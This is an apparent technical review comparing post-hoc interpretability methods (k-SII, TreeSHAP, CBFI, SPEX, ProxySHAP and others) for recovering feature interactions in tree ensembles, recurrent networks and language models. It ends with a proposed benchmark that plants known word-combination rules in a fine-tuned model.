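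Four methods each rank the 28 possible pairs of eight features by the size of their interaction scores. If a function has k interacting pairs, a method's precision is the share of its top k pairs that truly interact. k-SII is a version of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the output. TreeSHAP interaction values extend TreeSHAP's exact scores for tree ensembles to pairs. Oh's own method, localized case-based feature importance (CBFI), measures a pair's interaction while all other features keep the values they have in the case. These three methods rank the pairs separately for each case, while the H-statistic ranks them once for the whole model.

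| Model explained | k-SII | TreeSHAP | CBFI | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.000 | – | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Boosted trees | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.543 |
| Multi-layer network | 0.948 | – | 0.856 | 0.152 |

For the fitted models, each of the first three methods scored a true pair above a false one with probability between 0.955 and 0.993. When Oh averaged the scores over cases, all three ranked the true pairs first in every scenario.

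k-SII followed the same procedure for the true function and the fitted models, running all 256 subsets of features against 100 background cases. Its precision fell because the fitted models differ from the true functions. On an eighth function, which was purely additive, its largest interaction score was exactly 0 for the true function, but 0.012 standard deviations of the output for the network and 0.042 for the random forest. These small interactions have no counterpart in the process that made the data. They are largely real features of the models, so a method that hid them would describe the models less faithfully.

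Small spurious interactions can outrank a true one where the true one is weak. In the first scenario, the interaction of x₃ and x₄ in a given case is 5(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5), which is 0.025 at x₃ = 0.55 and x₄ = 0.6. The largest spurious k-SII score for the network averaged 0.022 standard deviations, which would be about 0.026 in this scenario. k-SII would then rank a false pair first, even if it had measured both interactions correctly. This also explains why averaging over cases restores the right order. The drop in precision also reflects random variation in the background cases, which can enlarge a small spurious interaction in a fitted model but can't give a false pair a nonzero score in the true function.

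The H-statistic probably fails on the network for a different reason, namely that it can be high for pairs that hardly affect the output.

On real data nobody knows the true function, so checks are weaker. In a random forest that predicts medical charges, Oh found that a high body-mass index amplifies the effect of smoking and a lower one weakens it. As an independent check, Oh changed each person's smoking status and compared the resulting change in the prediction with CBFI's importance score for smoking. The two correlated at 0.96, but for a yes-or-no feature they are nearly the same quantity. CBFI replaces a person's smoking status with that of random other people, so its score is the effect of changing the status times the share of people with the other status. The correlation therefore shows that the software works but gives little evidence about whether the interaction with body-mass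 index is real.

### Networks trained on formal grammars

In an earlier experiment, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*) tried to control what their networks learned. They trained small recurrent networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes on training or test data. In the simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical, and the remaining symbols are random, so the only interaction that matters is between the first two symbols.

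The methods have to replace the symbols they treat as unknown. Jumelet and Zuidema tried replacing them with zeros, with symbols from well-formed strings and with symbols from corrupted strings. A score of 1 means the right pair always ranked first, and random rankings score about 0.5.

| Method | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
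| Archipelago (keeping only the pair) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Every method could find the interaction perfectly, but each missed it in some cases when zeros replaced the unknown symbols. Integrated Hessians went from perfect performance to worse than random when the replacements came from corrupted strings.

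The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact with the one that closes it. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.555 when brackets were replaced with zeros, 0.989 when the replacements fitted the remaining brackets, and 1.000 when each bracket was replaced with the same bracket of the other type.

A network could reach perfect accuracy on the bracket strings by counting brackets of each type, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that it can do so only by following the grammar. They corrupted each string by changing one bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type. A network could therefore classify every string without learning which brackets belong together. The score of 1.000 suggests that theirs did learn this, since a network that only counted would give many unmatched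 pairs the same score as matched ones. But the shortcut shows that it is hard to infer a trained network's interactions from its accuracy.

The right answer is even less certain for natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the methods to RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on according to a syntactic parser. The best combination scored 0.757. Zeros gave the Shapley interaction index its highest score, 0.746, although they had done badly on the bracket language. Success on a small artificial language therefore didn't predict which settings would work on a larger model. A low score is also ambiguous, because RoBERTa may judge sentences without relying much on these dependencies.

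### Inputs with hundreds of features

Running the model on every subset of features is easy for eight features, but 25 features have 33.6 million subsets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to texts of more than a thousand words by assuming that only a few interactions are strong.

Their method masks some of the words in a text and records the model's output. Mathematically, any such output is a sum of parity terms. Each term belongs to a set of words and adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether an even or odd number of those words is unmasked. A thousand words have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, far too many to fit. If only a few are large, SPEX can find them in three steps:

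1. It runs the model on structured families of masks, chosen so that a standard calculation sorts all the terms into 256 groups and gives the total of each group. With few large terms, many groups contain only one.
2. It repeats each family with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. A term changes sign if an odd number of its words were switched, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, recovers the set even if small terms disturb some signs.
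3. It subtracts the terms it has found from every group and searches again, since a group that held two large terms may now hold one.

For texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, this takes three families of 256 masks in 56 versions each, or 43,008 runs of the model.

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by R², the share of variance in the model's output that the terms predict across 10,000 new random masks. They tested a small film-review classifier, and they tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on two question-answering datasets. DROP requires steps such as counting, and HotpotQA requires combining sentences from several articles.

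| Task | Length | Model calls | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best other interaction method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
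| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

The other interaction methods list every possible interaction up to a chosen size, so they were too slow for long texts. They did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA texts of 16 to 63 sentences. On the longest film reviews, SPEX found about 82 terms on average, fewer than the number of words. But SPEX looks for a short list, so finding one doesn't prove that the model has few interactions. The 29% of variance that the list leaves unexplained could come from thousands of small interactions.

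Another approach is to fit a tree ensemble to the model's outputs and read the interactions from the trees. Suppose a leaf adds 2 to the output if word 1 is present and word 2 is masked. If xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is masked, the leaf contributes 2x₁(1 − x₂) = 2x₁ − 2x₁x₂, which includes an interaction of −2 between the two words. Summing such terms over all leaves gives the ensemble's interactions.

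ProxySPEX (2025) extracts parity terms from the trees, which becomes very slow when the trees are deep. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which uses a faster formula that works leaf by leaf. The trees never match the model exactly, so scores computed from them alone describe the trees rather than the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the model and the trees and adding them to its scores.

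The correction can do more harm than good. For Shapley interactions of up to k features among n, the correction's variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of model calls. With 100 features and the same number of calls, this ratio is 100 times larger for triples than for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is far larger than n^(k−1).

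ProxySHAP was tested on 54 datasets, including tables, images, texts and molecules, some with more than 1,000 features. It usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. Its scores were compared with exact index values wherever these were available. For up to 25 features, the exact values came from running every subset. The tests on larger tables used tree models and those on molecules used graph networks, because exact algorithms exist for both. Other tests used artificial functions with known interactions.

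No exact values were available for CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, so the explanations were tested by adding or removing the words and image patches they ranked highest and measuring how quickly the score changed. The tests used 60 to 72 words and patches per case and 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. ProxySHAP again did better than ProxySPEX and the method originally used for CLIP, but the correction brought no improvement.

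Comparison with exact values is a stronger test than R² because it checks the interaction scores themselves. But it tests only how well the method approximates the fitted model, not whether the model learned the interactions in its data. Many of the explained models of tabular data were also boosted trees, which may favour an approximation made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models.

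### Faithful approximations with the wrong interactions

A high R² can hide an important interaction because it averages over random masks. Suppose a model's output for a text is

x₁ + 2x₂x₃…x₁₁

where each x is 1 if a word is present and 0 if the method masks it. The complete text gets a score of 3, and 2 of those points come from ten words acting together. But if the method masks each word with probability 1/2, all ten are present in only one of 1,024 masks. An explanation that mentions only x₁ then has an R² of about 0.98, although it misses two thirds of the output for the text that someone wanted explained.

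Long texts make this worse because random masks of a 1,000-word review nearly always leave between 450 and 550 words, so they reveal little about how the model reads the complete review. Kang and colleagues therefore also removed only the words or sentences that each method considered most influential. On long texts, removing those chosen by SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by single-feature methods. This shows that the chosen words matter, but not that SPEX grouped them correctly.

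Another test compared SPEX's interactions with the HotpotQA sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer each question. Its ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than those of other methods did. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But the marks show which sentences a person needs, and a language model may get its answer in another way. The measure also scores individual sentences rather than groups, so a pair drawn from three marked sentences gets a full score even if the model needs all three together.

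Changing the text to test a surprising claim gives better evidence. Kang and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B about a trolley that is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence of the prompt adds that pulling it could cause strain. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. According to SPEX, many words in that sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer, although the sentence gives another reason not to pull. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This confirmed the claim about the sentence as a whole, but not the three-word interaction that SPEX had found in it.

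### Obstacles to recovery

The **number of subsets** is the obstacle that researchers have reduced most. Besides using SPEX and tree approximations, they can rule out whole families of interactions at once. Choi and colleagues check whether the slope for a feature varies with the other features. If it doesn't, no interaction includes that feature. The same test works for larger sets. With 20 features, showing that no interaction extends a given pair rules out all 262,143 larger sets that contain it. The test also keeps features that form an exclusive-or, which have no effect on their own, because it measures changes in a feature's effect instead of its average.

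A complete search can still miss interactions. Oh hid five interacting pairs among up to 200 features and trained tree ensembles on the data. With 200 features, TreeSHAP, which calculates its scores exactly, ranked 74% of the true pairs in the top five. The misses must therefore come from what the trees learned or from pairs whose interaction was weak in the case being explained.

**Dense and high-order interactions.** How many interactions a model has depends partly on how one writes it. An exclusive-or of ten words is a constant plus a single parity term, but it takes 1,023 terms as a sum of products. An output that requires all ten words to be present is a single product, but it takes 1,024 parity terms, each of size 1/1,024 and easy to mistake for noise. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues set SPEX to look mainly for terms with up to five words, and they say the method can fail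 if the interactions aren't sparse.

Trees have the opposite weakness. A single path can represent a rule that requires ten words to occur together, but greedy tree-growing algorithms struggle with the exclusive-or of two words. If neither word has an effect on its own, splitting on one doesn't improve the fit until the tree has also split on the other. With a thousand words to choose from, the algorithm may never split on the right two.

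High-order interactions seem to occur in practice. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, the method that fits all interactions of up to four sentences reached an R² of 0.84. This suggests interactions among five or more sentences account for about a sixth of the variance, although every question can be answered from at most three sentences.

**Correlated features and unrealistic inputs.** Some of those interactions may exist only because half the text is missing. They are real properties of the model's function, but weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text. The experiments with grammars show that the choice of replacements alone can determine whether a method succeeds.

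Drawing replacements from similar cases avoids some unrealistic inputs, but in Oh's correlated scenario it lowered CBFI's precision to 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for boosted trees. Correlation also affects what the model learns. When one feature was a near-copy of another, the boosted trees relied mainly on one of them, and CBFI classified the copy as inactive in 72% of cases, which is correct for the model but not for the data.

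When the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap use the same reference distribution, they give a pair of features different scores only because they count interactions among three or more features differently towards the pair's score. Their disagreement therefore doesn't mean that they failed to find interactions.

Even a correct interaction score for the right pair of features may not show how they work together. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have savings or a guarantor, and half of all applicants have savings and, independently, half have a guarantor. An applicant with both gets an interaction score of −1/4, because either would have been enough. If the lender instead requires both, an applicant with savings but no guarantor also gets −1/4, because the savings are useless without a guarantor. Oh tried to tell such cases apart in fitted models using only the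 applicant's own feature score and the pair score, and the accuracy was 0.

CBFI also measures what the other features achieve without the one in question, and it identified 74% of the first kind and 76% of the second. The same rules worked about as well on k-SII scores, so analysts can get this information from Shapley-type scores if they also use the scores of the remaining features.

### Conditions for success and a further test

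Post-hoc methods can recover a fitted model's interactions if there are few enough features to test the model on every subset of them, or if the strong interactions are few and each involves only a few features. The values that replace hidden features must also give the model inputs it handles normally. Results are more reliable for averages over many cases than for one decision, where a true interaction may be weak. Conclusions about the data also require the model to have learned the true function closely. High accuracy on test data makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it.

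For large language models, nobody has a list of the true interactions to check post-hoc methods against. Researchers could create part of one by fine-tuning a model to change its answer only when certain words occur together in a long text. For instance, the model might recommend refusing a loan only if the application contains "seasonal", "overdraft" and "guarantor". To check that the model had learned exactly this rule, they would try all eight combinations of the three words in hundreds of otherwise ordinary applications.

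They could then vary one obstacle at a time: the number of words in a rule, the number of rules, how often the words occur together in ordinary text, and the replacements for masked words. They would give SPEX, ProxySHAP and other methods the same number of model calls and count how many of the planted interactions each method found. To check any other interaction a method reported, they would change its words in the complete text, one at a time and together, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen sets of words.

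If a method missed most of the planted rules, there would be little reason to trust its other findings. Recovering most of them would be less conclusive, because planted rules may be stronger and simpler than the interactions a model learns from ordinary text. Testing the other interactions the method reports would show how many are real, but not how many the method missed.
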